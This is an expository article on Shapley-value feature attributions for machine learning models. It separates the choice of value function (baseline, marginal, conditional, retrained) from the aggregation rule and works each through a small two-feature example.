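# Value functions and aggregation rules in game-based explanations of machine learning models

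## What are the two choices inside a game-based explanation?

A game-based explanation of a machine learning model treats the model's input features as players in a cooperative game and divides the model's output among them. Cooperative game theory is the mathematical study of how a group can share what its members have earned together. Its best-known sharing rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the most widely used explanation method, which is based on the Shapley value.

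### Attributions and missing features

A trained model is a function f that takes a list of d numbers, the features, and returns a prediction. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, debts and years of employment and return a probability of default. Large neural networks and tree ensembles use so many operations to compute their output that nobody can tell what role a feature plays by looking at the parameters. A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each feature one number for its contribution to the output.

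If a linear model predicts β0 + β1·x1 + … + βd·xd, the obvious attribution to feature i is βi·xi. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this implicitly assumes zero is the right value to compare the feature's actual value with.

Most models are not linear, and a common way to explain them is to remove a feature and measure how much the prediction changes. But a model usually can't run with a feature missing. A program that computes x1 + x2 + x1·x2, for example, needs a number for x2. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) start from this problem in *Explaining by Removing*. An analyst can train a second model without the feature, as some methods do, but this compares two models that may have learned different things. To study the original model, the analyst has to replace the feature's value with something else.

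### Coalitions, games and the Shapley value

A coalition is a set of features that the analyst treats as present while treating the others as absent. With d features there are 2^d coalitions, including the empty one and the full one. A value function v assigns a number to each coalition. Game theorists also call it the characteristic function, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term "contribution function". A game consists of the features and a value function, so a game with three features has eight values and one with twenty features has more than a million.

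The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is the change in value when i joins:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

This number depends on which players are already in S. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives the example of a landlord who owns a cornfield but does not work, and peasants who own no land. A coalition produces whatever crop its peasants can raise if it includes the landlord, and nothing otherwise. Suppose there are two peasants, who raise a crop worth 6 if one works and 9 if both do. A peasant adds 6 when joining only the landlord, 3 when joining the landlord and the other peasant, and nothing when the landlord has not yet joined.

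Shapley's solution pays each player their expected marginal contribution when the players arrive one at a time and all orders are equally likely. The landlord arrives first, second or third with equal probability and adds 0, 6 or 9, so the landlord's value is 5. The peasants are interchangeable and get 2 each. The three payments add up to 9, the worth of the whole crop.

For a game with d players, the same idea gives the formula

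φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of members of S. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can arrive in |S|! different orders, the players after i can arrive in (d − |S| − 1)! orders, and there are d! orders in all. With three players, a player's contribution to the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the contributions to the two single players have weight 1/6 each, and the contribution to the pair has weight 1/3.

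The Shapley values always add up to v(all features) − v(no features), a property called efficiency. In any one joining order, each player's contribution is the change in v when that player joins, so the contributions add up to the total change from the empty coalition to the full one. Averaging over orders leaves that total unchanged. Shapley also proved that no other rule combines efficiency with symmetry and additivity, and many authors on explanation have relied on this result.

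### A model with two features

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, use a model small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = x1 + x2 + x1·x2

For the input x = (2, 1), the prediction is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. We also assume that in the data both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.5, so they tend to be high or low together. The calculation below does not use this distribution, but several other value functions do.

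The simplest value function replaces every absent feature with 0. It is a special case of the baseline value function, which sets absent features to fixed reference values. It produces this game:

| Coalition | Input to the model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| no features | (0, 0) | v(∅) = 0 |
| feature 1 | (2, 0) | v(1) = 2 |
| feature 2 | (0, 1) | v(2) = 1 |
| both features | (2, 1) | v(1,2) = 5 |

Two features can join in two orders. If feature 1 joins first, it raises the value from 0 to 2 and gets 2. Feature 2 then raises the value from 2 to 5 and gets 3. If feature 2 joins first, it raises the value from 0 to 1 and gets 1. Feature 1 then raises the value from 1 to 5 and gets 4.

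| Joining order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2, then 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The two orders disagree only because of the product x1·x2. At this input the product is 2, and it appears only once both features are present, so the feature that joins last is credited with all of it. Averaging the two orders gives each feature half of the product, so feature 1 gets 2 + 1 = 3 and feature 2 gets 1 + 1 = 2. For any input, this game gives feature 1 the amount x1 + x1·x2/2 and feature 2 the amount x2 + x1·x2/2. Without the product, both orders would give 2 and 1, so averaging would change nothing. Lundberg and Lee average over all orders for the same reason, since in SHAP the order matters whenever the model is non-linear or the features depend on one another.

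### Where a person decided something

The attributions 3 and 2 look like facts about the model, but the calculation contains two decisions that the model did not settle.

One option is to set absent features to zero. This is an established practice, and Covert and colleagues list Occlusion, RISE and CXPlain as methods that use it. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in semiconductor production, instead describes a baseline that gives each absent variable its population mean, though it mentions zero as a choice for image pixels.

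Zero can also mean different things in two versions of the same model. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that takes a person's height, weight and gender. When men are coded as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0, which suggests that being male has no effect on the prediction. When men are coded as 1 and the model's coefficients change to match, the same man gets the same prediction, but the attribution to his gender is −10.

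In the two-feature model, suppose the analyst fills the gaps with 1 instead of 0. The four coalition values become v(∅) = 3, v(1) = 5, v(2) = 3 and v(1,2) = 5. The Shapley value of feature 1 is now 2. That of feature 2 is 0, because its actual value is 1 and replacing it with 1 changes nothing. The total to be shared also falls from 5 to 2, because the comparison now starts from a prediction of 3.

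The other decision is to give both joining orders equal weight. An aggregation rule turns the 2^d coalition values into d attributions, and the Shapley value is one of many such rules. An analyst who knows that feature 1 causes feature 2 might count only the order in which feature 1 joins first. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a proposal of this kind. With the original zeros, that analyst would report 2 for feature 1 and 3 for feature 2. The total is still 5, but the ranking of the two features is reversed.

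Before making either choice, the analyst has to pick the explained quantity, which is the amount to be shared out. It can be the model's loss or the variance of its output, but here, as in most applications, it is a single prediction.

### Observed values and invented values

Game theory textbooks rarely discuss where the value function v comes from, because in their examples the situation supplies it. Both Chen and colleagues and Covert and colleagues introduce games through a company whose profit depends on which employees work. If only two employees come in one day, an accountant can record the company's profit for that day. Trying every combination of staff would be impractical, and profits vary for other reasons too, but a person could at least find out each v(S).

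Economic games also require some judgement. Shapley defines v(S) as the amount a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do, and he warns that this number does not always describe a game adequately. It can be too low, for instance, when the worst threats against a coalition would also hurt the players who make them. One can settle whether the numbers fit a real situation by studying that situation.

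A machine learning model offers no such situation to study. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) say that the analyst has a model, a data distribution and a test point. None of these assigns a value to a set of features. Kumar and colleagues note that the full coalition has an obvious value, the prediction f(x), but that each method must specify v for all the smaller coalitions. In the two-feature game, the model and the input fix the 5, while the 0, the 2 and the 1 also depend on the zeros. With ten features, the analyst has to define 1,023 of the 1,024 values.

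The model returns 2 for the input (2, 0), which anyone can check. The invented part is the claim that (2, 0) means "feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent". Running the model cannot confirm that claim, because the model has no state in which feature 2 is absent.

### The claim that the value function matters more

For several years, researchers paid more attention to the sharing rule than to the game. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) criticized existing papers for concentrating on the axioms behind the Shapley value and on fast ways to compute it, and for giving little justification for the games they used. They also showed that subtle differences between those games can lead to large differences in the attributions for the same prediction. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) observes that the Shapley value is unique for a given game, but methods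 use the model, the training data and the context of the explanation in different ways, and so produce different "Shapley values" for the same model.

Il Idrissi and colleagues generalise these complaints. They argue that aggregation is distinct from the choice of value function, and that the value function is the most significant decision in feature attribution. In their account, an aggregation rule only summarises the 2^d coalition values as d numbers. They therefore argue that no rule can correct a badly chosen value function, and that the usual axioms justify the summary but not the values that go into it. They insist on only one property, efficiency, because it ties the attributions to the quantity being explained.

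Their argument is based on theory and small analytical examples, and the two-feature model only partly supports it. Changing the reference value from 0 to 1 changed the total to be shared between the features, and no efficient rule could have changed that total within the original game. But changing the weights of the joining orders was enough to reverse the ranking of the features, and many users read an attribution mainly for its ranking.

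The thesis therefore makes two claims, either of which could be false on its own. The first, that choosing a value function is fully separate from choosing an aggregation rule, would be false if the meaning or merits of a value function depended on the rule that summarises it. The second, that the value function should come first, would be false if switching rules changed explanations as much as switching value functions does on real models and data.

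## Who separated the two choices, and how do their frameworks divide a method?

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, described 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. To their knowledge, no earlier work had considered all three together. Most earlier authors had presented a value function and the Shapley value together as one named method.

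### One name for a game and a rule

The Interactions Method for Explanation (IME) is an early example. In 2009, Štrumbelj and colleagues trained a separate model for every subset of features and applied the Shapley value to the predictions. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko used a single model and averaged its output over values of the absent features, drawn uniformly from each feature's range. Both versions are called IME and use the same aggregation rule, but they apply it to different games.

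Quantitative Input Influence, which Datta and colleagues published in 2016, came closer to separating the two choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, credit it with distinguishing the question about influence from the procedure that estimates the answer. But an estimation procedure differs from an aggregation rule, because the rule defines the number that the procedure tries to compute.

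Lundberg and Lee combined the two choices again in SHAP in 2017, although their uniqueness theorem justifies only the aggregation rule. They defined SHAP with the conditional value function, which averages the model's output over the absent features given the values of the present ones. Their practical algorithm, KernelSHAP, uses the marginal value function, which averages over the absent features without conditioning on the present ones. When features are correlated, the two functions define different games, but people call the results of both "SHAP values".

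By 2021, researchers had studied the three parts of a method unevenly. *Explaining by Removing*, the journal version of Covert and colleagues' framework, cites nine earlier works on how to remove features, five on how to summarise a game, and only two on which model behaviour to analyse.

### Three choices and three functions

Covert and colleagues represent each choice by a mathematical function. The removal choice produces a subset function F(x, S), which takes an input x and a coalition S and returns a prediction. F must return the same prediction for any two inputs that agree on the features in S, so the values of absent features cannot affect it. If F also agrees with the original model when all features are present, they call it a subset extension of the model.

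The choice of behaviour produces a set function u(S), which gives each coalition one number. This number can be the prediction, the negative of the prediction's loss, or the negative of the average loss over a dataset. The minus sign means that informative features raise the value. Finally, an explanation mapping E takes the whole set function and returns either d numbers or a selection of important features.

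In the two-feature model, the subset function that sets missing features to zero predicts 0, 2, 1 and 5 for the four coalitions. If the analyst explains the prediction, these numbers are also the values of the set function, and the Shapley value gives the features 3 and 2. Suppose instead that the analyst keeps the same removal and rule but explains the squared error, and that the true outcome is 4. The set function is then the negative squared error, with values −16, −4, −9 and −1, and the Shapley value gives the features 10 and 5. Their sum, 15, is the amount by which the two features together reduce the error.

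A value function therefore combines the first two choices, and the aggregation rule is the third. Separating the explained quantity from how features are removed makes some relations between methods easy to see. For example, LossSHAP divides the loss on one example among the features, and SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) divides the average loss over a dataset. The Shapley value of an average game is the average of the individual games' Shapley values, so SAGE's attributions are LossSHAP's attributions averaged over the dataset.

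In the journal version, Covert and colleagues call the three choices independent, meaning that any combination is possible. They arrange removal methods and summary techniques in a grid and treat its empty cells as opportunities for new methods, and in their experiments they built more than 60 new combinations. This independence lets an analyst compute any combination, but some combinations may not have a useful interpretation.

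The labels in the grid are also coarser than the functions they describe. Two methods, L2X and REAL-X, have identical entries for all three choices. Both train a second model to imitate the original from partial inputs, and both select a subset of features that preserves the prediction. But REAL-X trains its second model differently, so the label "surrogate model" covers two different subset functions, and the two methods produce different explanations.

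### Known methods by removal, quantity and rule

The table below follows Covert and colleagues' classification. Occlusion and RISE, both designed for images, hide parts of the picture. LIME fits a simple additive model to the original model's predictions on altered copies of an input. A permutation test shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much worse the model performs.

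| Method | What replaces absent features | Explained quantity | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Conditional or marginal average | One prediction | Shapley value |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal average | One prediction | Shapley value |
| SAGE | Conditional average | Loss against the true labels, over the dataset | Shapley value |
| Shapley effects | Conditional average | Loss against the full model's output, over the dataset | Shapley value |
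| Permutation test | Marginal average | Loss against the true labels, over the dataset | Leave-one-out |
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Leave-one-out |
| RISE | Zeros | One prediction | Mean value of coalitions that contain the feature |
| LIME for images | Default values chosen by the user | One prediction | Coefficients of the additive model |
| LIME for tabular data | Random values that depend on the actual value | One prediction | Coefficients of the additive model |

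Occlusion and RISE differ only in the last column. In the two-feature game with zeros, leave-one-out assigns 5 − 1 = 4 to feature 1 and 5 − 2 = 3 to feature 2. RISE's experiments include each feature with probability one half. At that setting, RISE assigns feature 1 the mean of 2 and 5, or 3.5, and feature 2 the mean of 1 and 5, or 3.

Later frameworks classify a few of these methods differently. In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) list the variance of the model's output as the quantity that Shapley effects explain. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. For squared error, this disagreement doesn't change the attributions. The output of the two-feature model has variance 4.25, and either feature alone accounts for 2.75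 of it. The variance game therefore has the values 0, 2.75, 2.75 and 4.25, while the loss game has −4.25, −1.5, −1.5 and 0. The two games differ by 4.25 for every set of features, so their marginal contributions are the same and each feature gets 2.125 in both.

The entry for SAGE describes the method as defined. Fumagalli and colleagues note that SAGE uses the marginal average in practice, which produces a different game when features are correlated.

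The frameworks differ most on LIME. According to Covert and colleagues, LIME by default replaces a discrete feature in a table with a random value other than its actual one. They conclude that LIME does not fully remove features from tabular data, because the replacement depends on the value it was supposed to hide. They also object that blurring part of an image does not fully remove it, since a large object such as a mountain stays visible. Gevaert and Saeys, by contrast, describe LIME as inserting fixed baseline values and accept the tabular version under certain conditions. They give no such guarantee for images, because LIME first divides an image into segments and the number of segments varies between images.

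For tabular data, Covert and colleagues' description is safer to rely on because it follows the LIME software's default behaviour. Gevaert and Saeys' argument also requires LIME's coefficients to be linear in the model's output. They are linear under ordinary least squares, but not when LIME adds a penalty to keep most coefficients at zero, as it often does. Fumagalli and colleagues consider LIME related to their framework but not fully covered by it, because LIME also relies on a measure of distance between inputs.

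### Different boundaries around the value function

Il Idrissi and colleagues also divide a method into three parts: a quantity of interest, a value function and an allocation, their term for the result of an aggregation rule. They ask the analyst to choose the parts in that order. The value function only has to equal the quantity of interest when all features are present. It does not have to come from removing features and predicting from the rest.

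This freedom matters when the quantity is a variance. One value function assigns a coalition the variance its features explain on their own, and another assigns it the variance that remains once all the other features are known. Both assign 4.25 to the full coalition in the two-feature model, but the first assigns 2.75 to each single feature and the second assigns 1.5. The second does not fit easily into the scheme of Covert and colleagues, where a coalition's value depends on predictions from its own features.

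Gevaert and Saeys keep the distinction between removal and behaviour, but they describe removal through a functional decomposition, which writes the model as a sum of functions, one for each coalition, each depending only on that coalition's features. To find a coalition's function, the analyst removes all other features and subtracts the functions of the smaller coalitions it contains. If removed features are set to zero, the two-feature model splits into 0 for the empty coalition, x1 and x2 for the single features, and x1·x2 for the pair. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every decomposition of this kind corresponds to some way of removing features. The decomposition therefore covers the same removal methods, but describes them for all inputs at once, whereas a game contains only the numbers at one input.

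Fumagalli and colleagues cover fewer removal methods but order them along their first dimension, the influence of the feature distribution on the explanation. A baseline uses almost none of the distribution, the marginal average uses part of it, and the conditional average uses all of it. The order does not include training a new model for each coalition, which they leave to future work.

Covert and colleagues include retraining in their framework, as do Gevaert and Saeys, who use leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) to show that retraining gives different information. LOCO trains a model without one feature and records the loss in performance. If a feature gets a high LOCO score in a random forest, it is useful to random forests in general, whereas occlusion gives information about one trained model. A feature can strongly affect that model's output but matter little for its accuracy, in which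 case it gets a large occlusion score and a small LOCO score.

Sarpong and Commey divide methods by five specifications. Three of them concern what other frameworks treat as the value function: the value function itself, the reference input for comparison, and the distribution of altered inputs. These three overlap, because a baseline value function already includes a reference input. Sarpong and Commey list SHAP as an example under the value function, and occlusion and RISE under the distribution of altered inputs. This classification makes it hard to see that the Shapley value with a zero baseline, occlusion and RISE can all summarise the same four numbers in the two-feature game.

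### How much each framework can say about the rule

Covert and colleagues allow any function of the game as a summary. Their framework therefore includes methods that return a set of features, such as the three features that together preserve the prediction best. Gevaert and Saeys only allow weighted sums of the coalition values with fixed weights, which they call aggregation coefficients. For feature 1 in a two-feature game, the rules in the table other than LIME's look like this:

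- Shapley value: ½·v(1,2) + ½·v(1) − ½·v(2) − ½·v(∅)
- Leave-one-out: v(1,2) − v(2)
- RISE: ½·v(1,2) + ½·v(1)

Written this way, RISE differs from the Shapley value only because it never subtracts the values of coalitions without the feature. The coefficients can also assign a number to a group of features, so Gevaert and Saeys can include interaction measures that the earlier framework leaves out. Their main theorem connects all such methods to cooperative games.

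Fixed weights exclude rules such as proportional values, whose weights depend on the game. Il Idrissi and colleagues describe proportional values as helpful for detecting spurious features, meaning features that the model does not use. With two features, a proportional rule divides the total in the ratio of the features' individual values. In the zero-baseline game, it would divide 5 in the ratio 2 to 1, giving about 3.33 and 1.67.

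Il Idrissi and colleagues require efficiency, so they exclude a different group of rules. The total to be shared is 5, but the leave-one-out scores of 4 and 3 add up to 7, and the RISE scores add up to 6.5. Neither rule is therefore an acceptable allocation in their framework, although both belong to established methods.

Fumagalli and colleagues classify rules by how much of the interactions they assign to each feature. A pure effect is the change in the game's value when a feature joins the empty coalition, and a full effect is the change when it joins all the other features. A partial effect includes part of the interactions, and for single features it is the Shapley value. In the two-feature game, feature 1 has a pure effect of 2, a partial effect of 3 and a full effect of 4, because the three rules assign it none, half and all of the product x1·x2.

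This dimension connects methods that users rarely compare. Occlusion and the permutation test are both full effects, but occlusion uses a baseline and the permutation test uses a marginal average. The framework also covers partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with a feature and are not among Covert and colleagues' 26 methods. But the three levels do not cover RISE, or an average that gives some joining orders more weight than others.

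The interactions here are in the game and can exist even when the model has none. For the model x1 + x2 at the input (2, 1), with the same correlation of 0.5 and the conditional value function, feature 1 alone has the value 3, because x1 = 2 implies an expected x2 of 1. Feature 2 alone has the value 1.5, and both together have the value 3. Feature 1 therefore has a pure effect of 3 but a full effect of 1.5, even though the model has no product term. The correlation causes this difference, so the two dimensions of this framework do not vary independently.

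### Attributions that need more than a game

The other two specifications in Sarpong and Commey's list, the path and the conservation rule, apply to methods that the other classifications, which are based on coalitions, do not cover. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks and other differentiable models, moves the input gradually along a path from a reference to its actual value and adds up each feature's effect. A conservation rule passes a quantity backwards through a network's layers and keeps its total constant. It uses the network's internal layers, which are not part of a game between input features.

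In the two-feature model, a straight path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives 3 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2, the same as the Shapley value. A path that first raises x1 to 2 and then raises x2 to 1 gives 2 and 3, the same as the joining order in which feature 1 comes first. The path therefore seems to function as an aggregation rule.

The match no longer holds if x1²·x2 replaces the product in the model. This term equals 4 at the input (2, 1) and is zero when either feature is zero, so the Shapley value gives each feature 2. Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 about 2.67 and feature 2 about 1.33. The four coalition values cannot produce this split because they do not show how the output changes between the reference and the input. In Integrated Gradients, the path determines both which inputs the model evaluates and how the features share the change in output, so specifying the path settles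 part of both choices.

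## What can it mean for a feature to be absent?

To compute most value functions for a single prediction, the analyst keeps the present features at their actual values, fills in the absent ones and runs the model. If there are several ways to fill in the absent features, the analyst averages the outputs. These value functions differ in where the replacement values come from. The exception is retraining, which uses a new model for each coalition instead of replacing inputs to the original one.

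In the formulas below, x_S stands for the actual values of the present features, A for the set of absent features, and E for an average.

| Value function | Formula | Source of the replacement values |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | v(S) = f(x_S, r_A) | A reference input r |
| Uniform | v(S) = E[ f(x_S, U_A) ] | The range of each absent feature, with all values equally likely |
| Product of marginals | v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X′_A) ] | The distribution of each absent feature, with a separate draw for each |
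| Marginal | v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_A) ] | The joint distribution of the absent features |
| Conditional | v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_A) given X_S = x_S ] | Cases in which the present features have their actual values |
| Retrained | v(S) = f_S(x_S) | None, since f_S is a model trained on the features in S alone |

### A single reference input

An explanation that uses a fixed baseline compares the input with one other input. This makes sense when the other input is itself of interest. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may want to know how their application differs from a typical successful one.

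The main weakness is that the attributions depend heavily on the reference, as the two ways of coding gender showed, and often no reference is clearly neutral. In an image, zero means black, so a zero baseline mixes up how important a pixel is with how bright it is. Sarpong and Commey list this among the known problems of common baselines. They add that the mean is not a safe alternative, since the mean of the photographs in ImageNet is a uniform grey picture.

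### Independent random replacements

The 2010 version of the Interactions Method for Explanation uses uniform replacement, which shows how much the present features determine the prediction when the absent ones could take any value in their range. Uniform replacement requires very little knowledge of the data, but it gives rare extreme values as much weight as common ones.

Suppose that both features of the two-feature model range from −3 to 3 in the data. Replacements drawn uniformly from these ranges average 0, so the values of the four coalitions (none, feature 1, feature 2, both) are 0, 2, 1 and 5, as with the zero baseline. If one unusual record then raises the maximum of both features to 5, the replacements average 1. The game is now the same as with a baseline of 1, and the Shapley value of feature 2 falls from 2 to 0.

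Quantitative Input Influence avoids this problem by drawing each absent feature from its own distribution in the data, so that common values come up often and extreme ones rarely. The result shows how the prediction would respond if the absent features varied as usual but independently of one another. This is a weakness because features are usually related. In medical records, for example, drawing sex and pregnancy status separately would produce some records of pregnant men.

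In the two-feature model, the product of marginals again gives the game 0, 2, 1 and 5. The model is linear in each feature separately, so averaging over independent replacements with mean 0 has the same effect as inserting 0.

### The marginal game

The marginal value function draws the values of all absent features from the same record. This preserves the correlations among the absent features but removes their dependence on the present ones. The result shows how the model's output responds when someone sets the present inputs by hand and lets the others vary as they normally do.

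For two standard normal features, the average of X1·X2 equals their correlation, 0.5. The marginal game is therefore:

- v(∅) = E[X1 + X2 + X1·X2] = 0 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.5
- v(1) = E[2 + X2 + 2·X2] = 2
- v(2) = E[X1 + 1 + X1·1] = 1
- v(1,2) = 2 + 1 + 2 = 5

Feature 1 adds 1.5 to the empty coalition and 4 to the coalition containing only feature 2, so its Shapley value is 2.75. Feature 2 adds 0.5 to the empty coalition and 3 to the coalition containing only feature 1, so its Shapley value is 1.75. The two values sum to 4.5 because the baseline is now the average prediction of 0.5 instead of 0.

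*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) derives the general formula for a nearly identical model, x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2. Halving the product term to match the model used here gives feature 1 an attribution of x1 + x1·x2/2 − ρ/2, where ρ is the correlation. The correlation therefore only lowers each attribution by a constant, here 0.25.

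*The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes the marginal value function as a random baseline. The analyst calculates baseline attributions with each record in the data as the reference, then averages them. The marginal value function therefore still depends on a population of references instead of a single one. A bank that compares an applicant with all applicants will get different attributions from a bank that compares the applicant only with successful ones.

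The main weakness is that many of the filled-in inputs are unrealistic. When the analyst fixes x1 at 2 and draws x2 from the whole dataset, about 16% of the inputs have an x2 below −1, compared with about 1% of real cases with x1 = 2. A model may behave strangely on such inputs because few or none of them appeared in its training data.

### The conditional game

The conditional value function averages the model's output only over cases that match the values of the present features. The result is the output a person should expect from the model if they know only those values.

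With a correlation of 0.5, the expected value of either feature is half the known value of the other. Someone who knows that x1 = 2 should expect x2 to be 1, and someone who knows that x2 = 1 should expect x1 to be 0.5. The conditional game is:

- v(∅) = 0.5, as before
- v(1) = 2 + 1 + 2·1 = 5
- v(2) = 0.5 + 1 + 0.5·1 = 2
- v(1,2) = 5

Feature 1 adds 4.5 to the empty coalition and 3 to the coalition containing feature 2, so its Shapley value is 3.75. Feature 2 adds 1.5 to the empty coalition but nothing to the coalition containing feature 1, because its actual value equals its expected value given x1 = 2. Its Shapley value is 0.75. The total is again 4.5, so the marginal and conditional value functions divide the same amount differently.

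They also disagree about how the two features relate. The Harsanyi dividend of a pair is the part of its value that the smaller coalitions do not account for:

v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

In the marginal game the dividend is 5 − 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. A positive dividend indicates synergy, meaning that the two features add more together than the sum of their separate effects. In the conditional game the dividend is 5 − 5 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5, which indicates redundancy, because the two features carry some of the same information about the output.

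We can trace both dividends by splitting the model into the sum x1 + x2 and the product x1·x2. In the marginal game, the sum contributes nothing and the product contributes all 2.5, so the dividend reflects an interaction in the model's formula. In the conditional game, the product happens to contribute 0 at this input, so the whole dividend is the −1.5 that the sum contributes because the features are correlated in the data.

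A user who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell any of this, because each attribution already includes half of the dividend. Hiabu and colleagues show that this can mislead even when the value function stays the same. In their version of the model, with a correlation of 0.3 and the input (1, −0.7), feature 1 has a separate effect of 0.4, and its half of the dividend is −0.4. Its marginal Shapley value is therefore exactly 0, although the feature affects the prediction.

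The conditional value function has two main weaknesses. The analyst must know, for every coalition, how the absent features depend on the present ones, and can rarely learn this from a dataset. The method can also give credit to features that the model does not use.

### Models retrained without the feature

Retraining shows how well one could have predicted the outcome if the absent features had never been available. This is useful to know before paying to collect a feature. But, like a LOCO score, the result describes a family of models rather than the one in use.

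The result also depends on what kind of model the analyst retrains. Suppose the outcome equals x1 + x2 + x1·x2 plus random noise. A flexible enough method with plenty of data would learn the average outcome for each value of x1, and would reproduce the conditional game. If the analyst instead uses linear regression with a product term, removing x2 also removes the product term. The best remaining model is the line 0.5 + 1.5·x1, which predicts 3.5 at x1 = 2. Without x1, the corresponding line predicts 2. The game's values are then 0.5, 3.5, 2 and 5, the Shapley values are 3 and 1.5, and the dividend is 0.

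| Value function | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(1,2) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform from −3 to 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Product of marginals | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.75 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| Retrained regression | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

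Feature 1 ranks first in every row, but its lead over feature 2 ranges from 1 to 3. The three identical rows result from this simple model and its symmetric data. In a model with curved effects, such as x1², replacing an absent feature with its mean and averaging over a distribution would give different games.

### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

The disagreement between the marginal and conditional value functions is clearest in a model that uses only one of two correlated features:

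f(x) = x1

Both features have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and correlation ρ. In the marginal game, feature 2 never changes the output, so its Shapley value is 0 and feature 1 gets all of x1. In the conditional game, the expected value of x1 given only x2 is ρ·x2. Feature 2 therefore adds ρ·x2 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, ρ·x2/2, and feature 1 gets the remaining x1 − ρ·x2/2.

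At the input (2, 1) with a correlation of 0.5, the conditional attributions are 1.75 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2. If x2 is −1 instead, they are 2.25 and −0.25. The model still outputs 2, but feature 2, which the model does not use, now has a negative attribution, and feature 1's attribution is larger than the output.

Rozenfeld's *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) derives this result as a special case of a formula for linear models. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a more extreme version, in which two binary features always have the same value. The conditional Shapley value then splits the credit equally between the feature the model uses and the one it doesn't use.

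The Shapley value guarantees that a player who contributes nothing to the game gets nothing. This guarantee still holds here, because feature 2 does contribute to the conditional game. But many users want a guarantee that a feature the model doesn't use gets nothing. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* describes a regression model of diabetes progression that uses only three of ten features, yet the conditional attributions of the other seven are not zero.

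One version of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree-based models, approximates the conditional value function using information stored in the trees. Kumar and colleagues note that it gives no credit to features the model doesn't use, because the trees contain no information about them. A user who sees a zero could therefore wrongly conclude that the feature carries no information about the output.

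### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Whether the 0.25 is an error depends on what the explanation is for. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that both value functions are legitimate. The marginal one is better for finding out how a particular model computes its output, while the conditional one is better for learning about relationships in the data.

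Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal value function in general. They distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the numbers entered into a program. Income and education may influence each other in the world, but changing the income field on a form does not change the education field. The program's output depends only on the fields. To find out what one field does, the analyst should therefore change it without changing the distribution of the others, as marginal replacement does.

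Rozenfeld goes further and calls the conditional approach fundamentally flawed, because it treats a correlation as if each feature caused the other. This criticism is fair if someone reads the attributions as effects of changing an input. It is weaker if they only want to know what they can learn about the output from each feature, since a correlation is enough for that. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), which explains agents that learn by trial and error, presents both sides with the same one-feature example and then mainly uses the conditional version.

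Chen and colleagues tested their view on two tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

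This result was almost inevitable because, in a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is also the change that results from setting the feature to its mean. The experiment confirms that marginal attributions predict what happens when someone edits only one input. Real applicants may not be able to change one input alone, since someone who pays off a debt with their savings, for example, changes two features at once.

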